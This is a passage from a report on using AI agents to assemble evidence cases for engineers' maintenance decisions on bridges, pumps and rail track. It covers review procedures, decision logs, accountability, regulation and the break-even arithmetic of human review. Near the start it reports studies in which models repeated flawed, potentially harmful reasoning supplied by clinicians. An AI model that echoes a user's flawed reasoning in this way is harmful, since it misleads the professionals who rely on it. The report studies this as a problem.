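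Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When the models first read flawed reasoning that omitted the right diagnosis, they included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 31% of the flawed next steps that doctors had rated as potentially causing severe harm. Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote this study, the doctors' trial and the radiology study, so the three do not come from entirely separate groups.

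The remedy, which takes almost no extra work, is for the agent to write and save its case before it receives the engineer's view. It can then read that view and look for gaps, and the engineer can compare the two versions. In Siddique's formula, removing this influence sets r to 0 and raises the engineer-first total from 90% to 92%.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

An engineer who records a judgment first still sees the AI's recommendation afterwards. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that an AI should instead set out the evidence for and against each possible explanation, without recommending one, and leave the person to choose.

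In the specimen bridge case, the words "east end" in the work order suggest that the strengthening plates cover the corroded steel, but the inspector did not mention the plates, which suggests that they don't cover it. An engineer who saw these two records together, without advice to leave the bridge open, would have to decide how much weight to give each.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this idea on a quantity called the weight of evidence:

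weight = ln(chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / chance if it is false)

A weight is positive if the evidence supports the explanation and negative if it counts against it. Suppose an inspector would fail to mention the plates 10% of the time if they covered the corroded steel, and 60% of the time if they were somewhere else. That omission has a weight of ln(0.10/0.60), or −1.79. If the words "east end" are twice as likely to appear when the plates cover the corroded steel as when they don't, they have a weight of ln 2, or +0.69. The total is −1.10, which cuts the odds to a third of what they were. An engineer who began with even odds should put the chance that the plates cover the corrosion at 25%.

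The calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent and someone has good estimates of the probabilities. Nobody has such estimates for most maintenance records, so an agent that printed these weights could make guesses look like measurements. The agent can avoid this by describing the evidence in words.

Le and colleagues found in experiments that people who got evidence for and against each explanation made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation. However, the people who got evidence slightly underused the AI when it could have helped. Miller helped run this test of his own idea, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

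The main drawback is the extra effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. But it presents Miller's approach as better suited to experts in high-consequence fields, including critical infrastructure, when they have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. An operator could use them to schedule thousands of routine greasing jobs but withhold them when an engineer is deciding whether a bridge can stay open.

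### Planted errors

If the agent is accurate, an engineer may receive only about one bad case a month. An operator could add more by having software plant errors in copies of real cases, for example by changing a measurement or removing a record the agent had found. The software would then check whether the engineer noticed.

Researchers already plant errors to measure how much people rely on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave them plausible false statements. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and start without reading the task carefully. The study does not show that planting errors regularly would keep engineers alert.

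The argument for trying planted errors is that they give an early estimate of what share of the agent's errors an engineer catches. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time and an engineer gets 50 planted errors among 1,250 cases in a year. The engineer would then see a bad case about every four working days. If the engineer caught 35 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. Without planting, the engineer would see only 12 or 13 bad cases in the year, and the operator might not learn about the missed ones until something failed.

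If the engineer needs ten minutes to review the correct version after each planted error, the reviews take about eight hours a year. Lost trust could be a bigger problem than lost time, because engineers may resent the tests or start rejecting sound claims when they suspect a trick. The operator should tell engineers that some errors are planted, reveal each one as soon as the engineer has made a provisional decision, and use the results to improve the system before using them to judge anyone. The software must also keep the altered copy out of the maintenance records and block any work order until the engineer has seen the correct case.

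Removing a record is a more valuable test than planting a wrong number, because omissions are harder to catch. An operator that planted only wrong numbers might train its engineers to check numbers and neglect everything else.

### A procedure for one inspection decision

The table applies these remedies to the corroded girder in the specimen case, assuming that the engineer has at least an hour.

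| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent works alone | The agent collects the records and saves its case before it receives any view from the engineer | Experiments on doctors' cases, in which AI models copied the views they were given |
| 2. The engineer lists what to expect | Before opening the file, the engineer writes down the records it should contain, such as a drawing of any repair to girder 3 | Argument |
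| 3. The engineer records a first view | The engineer reads the collected records without the agent's conclusions, then enters a provisional decision and a reason | Experiments with mixed results: fewer errors from bad advice among the public, little overall gain among professionals |
| 4. The agent shows evidence for and against | The screen sets the 2023 work order beside the inspector's silence about the plates, and marks any records the engineer did not expect | Experiments by Le and colleagues, but none on maintenance |
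| 5. The agent challenges the first view | The agent reveals where its saved case differs, and the engineer gives a short reason for keeping or changing each disputed point | Argument, prompted by how rarely the radiologists changed their answers |
| 6. The engineer decides | The system stores the first view, the agent's case and the final decision together | Argument, although researchers need a first answer to measure reliance |
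| 7. The operator plants occasional errors | In a few cases, the agent's copy of the file lacks a record or contains a wrong figure, and the engineer sees the correct version before step 6 | Argument |

In step 5, the engineer has to respond to the agent's additions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest something similar for radiologists, who would write down their reasons for disagreeing with the AI on a critical finding or get a second radiologist's opinion. The researchers did not test either idea.

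If steps 2, 3 and 5 add ten minutes to each decision, they would add 250 hours across the 1,500 assets in IBM's trial. That is a third to a half of the time IBM's practitioners would need to collect the evidence by hand. An operator could reserve the full procedure for decisions to leave a damaged asset in service, lift a restriction or postpone a repair, where a missed fault could do the most harm.

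In an emergency, the engineer could read the agent's case first, as the experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggests, and choose an easily reversed precaution, such as a temporary weight limit. A second engineer who has not seen the case could carry out steps 2 and 3 the next day, before anyone lifts the limit.

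## Who answers for the decision?

An operator that follows the procedure for the corroded girder has the engineer's first view, the agent's case and the final decision in one file. Supporters of AI-built cases expect such files to make decisions more accountable, meaning that someone must explain each decision to people who can question it and act on the answer. Critics fear the files will mainly be used to find someone to blame.

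### From a linked case to an accountable engineer

The argument for accountability is that a case linked to its evidence shows what the operator knew on the day of the decision. A named engineer can then explain the choice, and other people can contest that explanation. After crews inspect or repair the asset, the operator can compare the outcome with the engineer's reasons.

Establishing what an operator knew is hard, as the long Oroville investigation showed. A stored case would at least have listed the documents the 2014 panel had when it ruled out both of the failures that later occurred.

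In the specimen bridge case, the engineer limited trucks to 15 tons because nobody had reported seeing the strengthening plates. That reason is specific enough to contest, but only by someone who can see the file. A haulage company could produce a photograph of the plates, or another engineer could argue that 15 tons is still too much.

A company that controls its own records can also leave facts out of its reports. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian more than 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its mandatory crash report, although its system's records showed it, according to NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026). The omission led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine.

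A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If an inspector later finds that the plates cover the corroded steel, the truck limit will have been unnecessary, but the engineer's reason for it was still sound given the evidence available in May.

Many outcomes together are more informative than one. Suppose engineers overrule 60 of an agent's proposals in a year, 40 because of local knowledge and 20 because they think the agent is too cautious. Later inspections support the engineers in 32 of the 40 local-knowledge cases (80%) but only 7 of the other 20 (35%). The operator should then add the local knowledge to its records, and ask for a second opinion before an engineer dismisses a warning as too cautious. Without a count like this, nobody can tell how often IBM's practitioners were right to override its tool.

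### What the decision record must hold

In 2023, driverless trucks at an Australian coal mine lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. As he was returning to the cab, the connection came back, and a truck reversed into the excavator. No one was injured. Steve Yates, an engineer who recounts the incident in the magazine of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), asks what authority governed the truck's return to automatic operation and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence of decisions. He argues that a system must be able to prove what it decided, under what constraints, from what data, with which model and on whose authority.

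An agent that builds cases only makes proposals, so the record must also cover the engineer's part. The table gives invented entries for the specimen bridge.

| What to record | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The case as the engineer saw it | Version 2, on screen at 09:10 on 20 May 2026 | Whether anyone changed the case after the decision |
| The system that wrote it | Agent release 4.1, with its model and standing instructions | Which other cases might contain the same fault |
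| The evidence as it stood | Copies of the inspection report, load rating and work order | What the records contained before any later correction |
| The agent's searches | "Girder 3, plates, drawings": nothing found | Whether the agent looked for a missing record |
| The sources the engineer opened | The work order and inspection report, but not the load rating | Which claims the engineer had no chance to check |
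| The engineer's first view | "Limit trucks until someone finds the plates" | Whether the agent's case changed the engineer's mind |
| The changes to the proposal | A 15-ton limit instead of no restriction | Where the engineer and the agent disagreed |
| The reason | "Nobody reported seeing the plates in May" | Whether the evidence supported the decision |
| The engineer's authority and workload | May restrict or close the bridge; sixth case that day | Whether the engineer could realistically have decided otherwise |
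| The follow-up | An inspector to find the plates and measure the web by 3 June | Whether the engineer's doubt was justified |

The record needs copies of the evidence because entries in a live database can change after the decision. If PG&E had corrected its entry for the San Bruno pipe after the explosion, a link from an earlier case would have opened the corrected entry, and the engineer who relied on the original would have looked careless.

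The log of opened sources is better evidence that an engineer missed a check than that they made one. An engineer who never opened the load rating cannot have checked it during the review, but one who had it open for two minutes may not have been reading it.

The system also has to keep its log when the connection fails. Yates points out that a service with a guaranteed uptime of 99.9% can still be down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year, and argues that systems should keep their logs locally and reconcile them later. Most maintenance cases can wait for the connection to return. But a storm that damages a bridge may also cut the connection, so the log could be missing the most urgent decisions.

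### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

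A deciding engineer could easily be left to answer for a decision that other people helped shape. The supplier designs the agent's searches, managers set the number of cases, and someone in purchasing chooses the product. If the engineer then accepts a case with a missing record, only the engineer's name is on the decision.

Blame can fall on one person even when no AI is involved. Arkansas dismissed the inspector who missed the Interstate 40 crack, although others had missed it before him.

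One reply is that a detailed record can protect the engineer. Suppose a technician filed a handheld reading for pump P-204 under the pump's other name, CWP2, and an agent missed it. If the search log shows that the agent never searched for CWP2, an engineer who knew both names could have noticed the gap. But if the log wrongly lists a search under both names, the engineer had little chance of catching the error, and the people who built and approved the search should answer for it.

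The record can divide responsibility this way only if it includes other people's decisions. It should name who approved the agent for this kind of asset, who set the review time and who chose the cut-off for flagging a case. The engineer also needs the power to refuse a case, ask for a measurement or take longer, without penalty.

Responsibility can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose one agent labels old work orders and another uses the labels to write cases. Each agent may have a competent owner, but there may be nobody checking for wrong labels that the second agent treats as fact. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* (2026), cites research that found a substantial share of failures in multi-agent systems arose at such hand-offs, and argues that each hand-off needs an owner.

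These measures help only if the operator is willing to record evidence against itself. An operator that writes its own logging rules could log the engineer's clicks minute by minute but leave out the meeting where managers halved the review time.

### Can anyone do this much reviewing?

In 2022, Ben Green made a broader criticism of the rules in many governments that require a person to review what an algorithm produces. As Samsami summarises it, such rules give responsibility to people who lack the information, time or standing to exercise it, and so make the system look legitimate without controlling it. Green wants institutions to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on it.

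That reverses the usual burden of proof. An operator would have to show that its engineers catch the agent's errors, for example with the planted-error tests, before it could defend the agent on the grounds that an engineer reviews every case.

It would also have to show that they have the time. Samsami argues that an operator must state its review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output, in a form that an auditor can check. The calculation is simple:

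weeks needed = cases × minutes per case / (60 × review hours per week)

If an agent flagged 20% of the 1,500 assets in IBM's trial, engineers would have 300 cases to review. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours. An engineer with six hours a week for reviews would need about 17 weeks.

| Review time per case | What the engineer can do | Total time | Weeks at six hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
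| 5 minutes | Open fewer than half of 12 citations, at a minute each | 25 hours | 4 |
| 12 minutes | Open all 12 citations, with no time left to think | 60 hours | 10 |
| 20 minutes | Open them all and consider the proposal for 8 minutes | 100 hours | 17 |
| 30 minutes | Do the same, plus the extra steps of engineer-first review | 150 hours | 25 |

To finish the queue in four weeks, a manager could assign about four engineers for six hours a week each, or cut each review to five minutes. Under either plan, the operator could report that an engineer had reviewed every case.

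The backlog also depends on how often the agent runs. At 20 minutes a case, the engineer gets through 18 cases a week, or 234 a quarter. If the agent produced 300 new cases every quarter, the queue would grow by 66 a quarter and reach 264 after a year. This would be a serious problem for any bridge that legally needs a new load rating within three months.

Putting the most urgent cases first would help if the ranking is right. But if the agent does the ranking, it also determines which cases wait 17 weeks, and a dangerous case with a missing record could easily end up near the bottom.

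No engineer makes a decision about the other 1,200 assets, so the operator has in effect let the agent decide that they can wait. Someone with authority should sign for that policy, and engineers should review a random sample of these assets. A 5% sample is 60 assets, or 20 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Even if all 60 were healthy, up to about 5% of the 1,200, or roughly 60 assets, could still have a missed problem.

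So the arithmetic supports Green's criticism of any operator that promises human review without giving engineers enough time to do it. Such an operator could limit the agent's output to what its engineers can review properly, or hire more engineers.

### When a tidy file hides a weak decision

A well-organised file can make a decision look sound even when the evidence is weak. The specimen case had page numbers, dates and a clear layout, but its proposal depended on plates that nobody had reported seeing.

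The danger grows if the agent also drafts the engineer's reasons. A language model can produce a persuasive reason for accepting or rejecting almost any proposal, and the engineer may sign it after a glance. The file would then contain an explanation that nobody had in mind when making the decision. An operator can prevent this by requiring engineers to write the reasons themselves, because even one clumsy sentence of their own is better evidence of their reasoning than a page written by the agent.

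A second engineer can test whether the way the file presents a case sways the decision. For a small sample of cases, this engineer would collect the records without the agent's help, make a decision and only then read the file. Doing this for 15 of the 300 flagged cases, at 40 to 50 minutes each, would take about 10 to 13 hours. If the two engineers often disagreed, the operator would know that the cases were less certain than the files made them look, although the comparison alone would not show which engineer was right.

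Written reasons also let people spot errors that a bare signature would hide. If Fern Hollow's plan of fracture-critical parts had included the reason for leaving out the legs, the inspectors who disagreed would have had a specific reason to challenge.

### US rules apply to the engineer

US civil engineering rules limit how an operator can use this software by specifying what a qualified person must do, although they do not regulate the software directly.

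The main limit is responsible charge, the duty to control the work and be able to answer questions about it. Samsami reports that the model law written by the national council of engineering licensing boards also requires full professional knowledge of the work and does not mention AI. An engineer who accepted a case but could not explain why the strengthening plates counted towards the bridge's strength would be at risk under licensing law, even if the operator had broken no AI rule.

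This definition gives an engineer grounds to refuse a case. An engineer who has five minutes to review a case and no access to the original drawings does not have control over the work. The definition also gives investigators a better test than a signature, since they can ask the engineer to explain the decision without looking at the screen.

The federal standards for bridge inspections require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout. Samsami searched the full text of the standards and found no mention of automated systems, artificial intelligence or drones. An agent that analysed photographs could therefore assist an inspection but not replace the team leader on site. The requirement does not cover the case that an agent writes at the office, where responsible charge is the main protection.

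Professional societies hold a similar position. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer. The first canon of NSPE's code of ethics requires engineers to put public safety, health and welfare first. Yates, writing as an NSPE member but not on its behalf, applies that duty to AI. He urges engineers to add questions about AI to their design reviews and to record any unanswered question as a finding.

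None of these rules sets a minimum review time, requires a log or makes a supplier publish error rates. They make clear who must answer for a decision, but leave the engineer and the employer to make sure that the engineer can answer for it.

### What the EU requires of oversight

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates the AI system itself and sets demanding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

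Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That partly meets Green's criticism, because appointing an overseer without authority would breach the rule. But neither article sets a minimum time per case, so an operator would still have to work out how many cases its reviewers can handle.

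High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and their users must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a bridge. The Fern Hollow Bridge's legs went unrepaired for more than 14 years, so an operator should keep the record of a decision for as long as the decision could affect the asset.

For critical infrastructure, these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by then is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. However, if the system is meant for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter for highway departments.

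### Is a case-building agent high-risk in the EU?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Samsami argues that this closed list omits bridges, tunnels and other structures, and that "management and operation" does not include inspection. On this reading, software that assesses the condition of a bridge would fall outside the high-risk class, although a civil engineer might consider it the most safety-critical part of a larger product.

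The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk because it helps to prevent a collapse. Bridges are therefore not entirely excluded. However, that system monitors load and does not assess corroded steel, so Samsami may still be right about inspection.

For other assets, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include a system that detects worn parts or the need for maintenance, if skipping the work could directly lead to physical harm. Yet the draft lists predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines among its examples of systems that are not high-risk.

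The difference appears to depend on what else protects the asset. The draft excludes the road tool because it is only one precaution among several, and the pipeline tool because the existing safety systems work independently of it. On that reasoning, an agent for P-204 would probably not be high-risk if a separate device shuts the pump down when it vibrates too much. The argument for exclusion is much weaker for an asset with no automatic protection, such as a buried water main.

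Even the examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's page lists a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns. But the page lists such a tool as not high-risk when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only adds to the decision-making process.

The 2026 amendment leaves the matter open. It excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or user assistance, but the European Union also added that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An operator could argue that a wrong case endangers nobody because an engineer has to approve it. Many people in the experiments accepted wrong advice, which weakens that argument.

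The draft guidelines also limit the infrastructure rule to cases where the user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

### Does gathering evidence count as preparation?

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence the decision. One ground for exemption is that the system only performs a preparatory task. The European Commission gives indexing, searching and linking as examples, and these make up a good part of case assembly.

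The table applies the draft guidelines to an agent that would otherwise be high-risk.

| What the agent does | Exempt? | Reason in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Finds, indexes and links an asset's records | Probably | These are preparatory tasks |
| Ranks records by how useful they are | Probably not | Ranking involves a judgment about the evidence |
| Proposes replacing the pump's bearing | No | A specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision |
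| Links an engineer's finished decision to the records | Probably | This improves human work that is already complete |
| Answers a finished decision with a substantially different one | Probably not | This goes beyond improving the human's work |

An agent that assembles a full case, including a proposed action, would therefore not qualify. A supplier cannot avoid this by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to put them in a lower class. Splitting the product into a search agent and an advice agent would not work either, because connected agents are assessed as one system under the draft.

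Removing the recommendation might be enough to obtain the exemption. The result would resemble Miller's proposal to show evidence for and against each explanation. However, the draft also rules out any "evaluation of the case", which could cover such a display.

The exemption assumes that preparatory work has very little influence on the decision. That is doubtful for asset records. An agent that only searched for records could still have determined the outcome at Oroville by missing the borehole logs.

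The exempt supplier would still have to document why the system qualifies, register it in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. But Article 14 would not require it to design the search tool for effective human oversight.

Using AI to analyse the decision record could create a high-risk system. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, and Samsami notes that there is no exemption if the software builds profiles of individuals. AI that scored each engineer on the records they opened and the planted errors they caught could fall under that rule, so an operator would need to classify each function of a product separately. It would be safer to have people analyse the logs and to use the results to improve the system.

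All of this could change, because the guidelines are a draft for consultation and even a final version would not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Guidance in the UK and elsewhere

Adelard's report for the UK's nuclear regulator is advice and creates no new duties. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors", who can diagnose an AI system's faults from their symptoms as they emerge. Such a supervisor would do more than check citations and would notice, for example, that an agent had started to miss handheld readings across a class of pumps. An engineer who sees one case at a time could not easily spot that, so the operator would need someone to look for patterns across the decision records.

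The report also distinguishes systems that keep learning in use from those that stop learning before deployment. For a system that keeps learning, someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Continual learning would also undermine the decision record. If the version of the agent that wrote a case no longer exists, investigators cannot rerun it to find out why it missed something.

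Since March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a London-based professional body, has required its members and regulated firms to keep registers of the risks from their use of AI. But its standard does not specify what a register should contain, according to Samsami.

Cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, the UK and several other countries published joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and warn against letting language models make safety decisions. An agent that can only read records and propose actions is consistent with this advice. A system in which clicking "accept" also changed a pump's settings would be much less consistent with it.

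The most recent warning comes from Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026). In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people with fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. An engineer's right to reject a case is much less useful if the operator no longer employs anyone who could assemble the evidence without the agent.

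## Which decisions still need the engineer as AI improves?

As an AI agent improves, an engineer who reviews its proposals has fewer wrong ones to correct and more right ones to overturn by mistake. Whether review still helps depends on the share of the agent's proposals that are right (a), the chance that the engineer corrects a wrong one (c) and the chance that the engineer overturns a right one (w).

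With review, a decision is wrong if the engineer misses an agent's error or overturns a good proposal:

error rate with review = (1 − a)(1 − c) + a × w

This is lower than the agent's own error rate, 1 − a, only if:

a < c / (c + w)

Suppose an engineer corrects 40% of wrong proposals and overturns 3% of right ones. The break-even accuracy is 0.40/0.43, or 93%.

| Agent's proposals that are right | Error rate without review | Error rate with review |
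|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.85% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.57% |

Sending engineers only the cases the agent is unsure about may not solve this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that the AI was unsure about, 46 of which it got right. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

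Results are better when reviewers check a file against fixed requirements, which is closer to an engineer's task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for this kind of review, on claims that a court may grant because the defendant has not responded. People with the assistant were generally more precise than those without it, showed no sign of missing more, and were significantly faster on most requirements.

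Another remedy is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), this did better than giving people the AI's advice, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

The break-even formula shows why. Suppose each engineer is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. The final decision differs from the agent's only if both engineers disagree with the agent, so c is 0.9², or 81%, and w is 0.1², or 1%. The break-even accuracy rises to 98.8%. If each engineer is right 80% of the time, it is only 94.1%.

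### When some errors cost far more than others

Weighting errors by cost can justify review that raises the error rate, as the pump example showed. The time spent on review also has a cost. If a missed defect costs M, a needless closure costs N and each review costs R, review saves money when:

(1 − a) × c × M > a × w × N + R

Suppose M is £500,000, which could represent a 1% chance of a £50 million collapse. N is £40,000, and R is £20, the cost of 20 minutes of an engineer's time. Assume that every wrong proposal leaves a dangerous defect in place and every wrong overrule closes a sound bridge.

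If the agent is right 95% of the time, 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. The engineer corrects 20 of them, saving £10 million, but wrongly closes about 28 bridges, costing £1.14 million. Review therefore raises the error rate but saves more than £8.8 million overall, and it continues to save money until the agent is right about 99.4% of the time. Because most of the saving comes from preventing rare collapses, the operator could go for years without seeing any benefit.

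If the agent errs only by raising false warnings, and the engineer wrongly overrules it only by dismissing real ones, the same review loses about £13.5 million. An operator could therefore let one engineer add a precaution but require a second to agree before anyone removes one.

Skipping review also has a break-even point. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates one for an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who had GPT-4 and guidance on using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

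If dropping a 20-minute review leads to one more wrong decision per 100, then 100 reviews prevent one error and take 2,000 minutes of an engineer's time. At £60 an hour, that time costs £2,000, so the review saves money only if an error costs more than that. A badly timed greasing job may well cost less, but a missed crack could cost far more.

### Arguments for keeping the engineer

Engineers often know things about a site that no record contains. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI who each draw on part of a common pool of information. The more their sources overlap, the less one can add to the other. People may neglect this overlap and treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. This is a much stronger argument for review by an engineer who knows the site than for review by someone who only reads the agent's file.

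A single agent can also repeat one mistake across many assets. Suppose 200 bridges have the same kind of crack, and there is a 1% chance that the agent checking them has a flaw that makes it miss all such cracks. The expected number of missed cracks is two, the same as if 200 engineers each checked one bridge and had an independent 1% chance of missing its crack. But the agent has a 1% chance of missing all 200, while the chance that the engineers miss more than seven is only about 0.1%. Engineers can share blind spots too, as the geologists at Oroville did.

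Another argument is that nobody knows how accurate agents are on rare, dangerous failures. Even a perfect trial score, such as the bridge-record agent's 100 correct citations in Texas, leaves room for doubt. The table shows how many cases in a row an agent must get right before an operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below a given limit. The last column assumes 300 cases a quarter.

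| Highest acceptable error rate | Correct cases needed in a row | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Under 3 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 3 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.5 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 25 years |

The agent would change long before a 25-year trial ended. Adelard notes that test results apply only to the version tested, and that an update will probably introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. However, the same arithmetic applies to engineers, and few operators have measured how often their engineers miss rare failures.

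Some researchers would keep people involved for broader reasons. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fully autonomous agents are premature because they invent facts, misread ambiguous instructions and cannot be held legally accountable. Licensing law already makes a named engineer answerable for many of these decisions. Public consent also matters, because people may accept a risk more readily when they know who decided to take it.

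### Arguments for handing decisions over

The strongest practical argument is the backlog. If one engineer takes 17 weeks to review 300 flagged cases, some defects will get worse while they wait. Human judgment also varies from person to person, as the 2001 study of bridge inspectors showed, so some decisions to overrule the AI may reflect which engineer was on duty.

Review can also use up the time the agent saves. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that reviewers can find an error in an AI's analysis only if they already know the right analysis or work it out themselves. It gives this as a reason to doubt the promised savings, not to drop the review. When a case links to its evidence, the argument applies mainly to what the case leaves out.

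Relying on people for inspections can leave defects undetected when machines are better at finding them. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* describes a test programme at the railroad BNSF that was ten times as effective at finding brake defects as visual inspection in rail yards. It also reports that some railroads had waited 18 to 24 months for decisions on waivers from federal rules, although the regulator is supposed to decide within nine months.

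### The dispute over track inspection

American railroads are now testing a partial handover to machines that measure the spacing, level and alignment of rails. These machines are not AI agents that write cases, but the question of how far to trust them is similar.

Federal rules require people to inspect busier track twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked to reduce this to twice a month and add monthly machine inspections. It argued defects would be found earlier and fewer inspectors would get hurt. The railroads also said safety had improved in extended tests with fewer human inspections, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections*.

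The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), allowed one visual inspection a week. Tony Cardwell, who leads the track workers' union BMWED, called the railroads' request "the most aggressive railroad safety rollback proposal in decades" in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (Cardwell, 2025).

BMWED argues that 74% of the defects inspectors find are of kinds the machines are not designed to detect, such as faulty fasteners and ties. In data that BNSF submitted before cutting inspections, people found 7,142 defects and the machines found 719. But only 156 of the defects people found concerned track geometry, which is mainly what the machines measure. The machines probably found more geometry defects overall, although people found at least 42 of the most serious ones and the machines found 10. The counts do not adjust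 for how often each method covered the track, so they are stronger evidence that the methods find different defects than that either method is better.

To keep the waiver, a railroad must run the machines at least monthly, have a qualified person review the data and verify each defect on site. If the machines find more than 2 defects, or more than 0.1 serious defects, per 100 miles, the railroad must return to the old inspection schedule the following week. The railroads had asked to be allowed to exceed the limits for two consecutive months, but the regulator refused.

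These limits count the defects that the machine finds, so a machine that misses defects makes the track look better than it is and helps the railroad keep its waiver. The regulator has other safeguards, including its own measuring vehicles, a requirement that the railroad report derailments within 24 hours, and the power to suspend the waiver.

Averaging can also hide a bad line. Suppose a railroad groups ten 100-mile lines, nine with one defect each and the tenth with ten. The group averages 1.9 defects per 100 miles and passes, although one line has five times the limit. BMWED objects to the railroads' broad groupings for this reason.

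### Does relying on AI weaken engineers' skills?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They build on Bainbridge's (1983) "irony of automation", in which people get less practice as machines do more but still have to take over when the machines fail.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Budzyń and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compares procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

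The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures, including detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with logic puzzles in which making AI help cheaper led people to use it more. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though part of the difference could be because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help. Later skill was more closely linked to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

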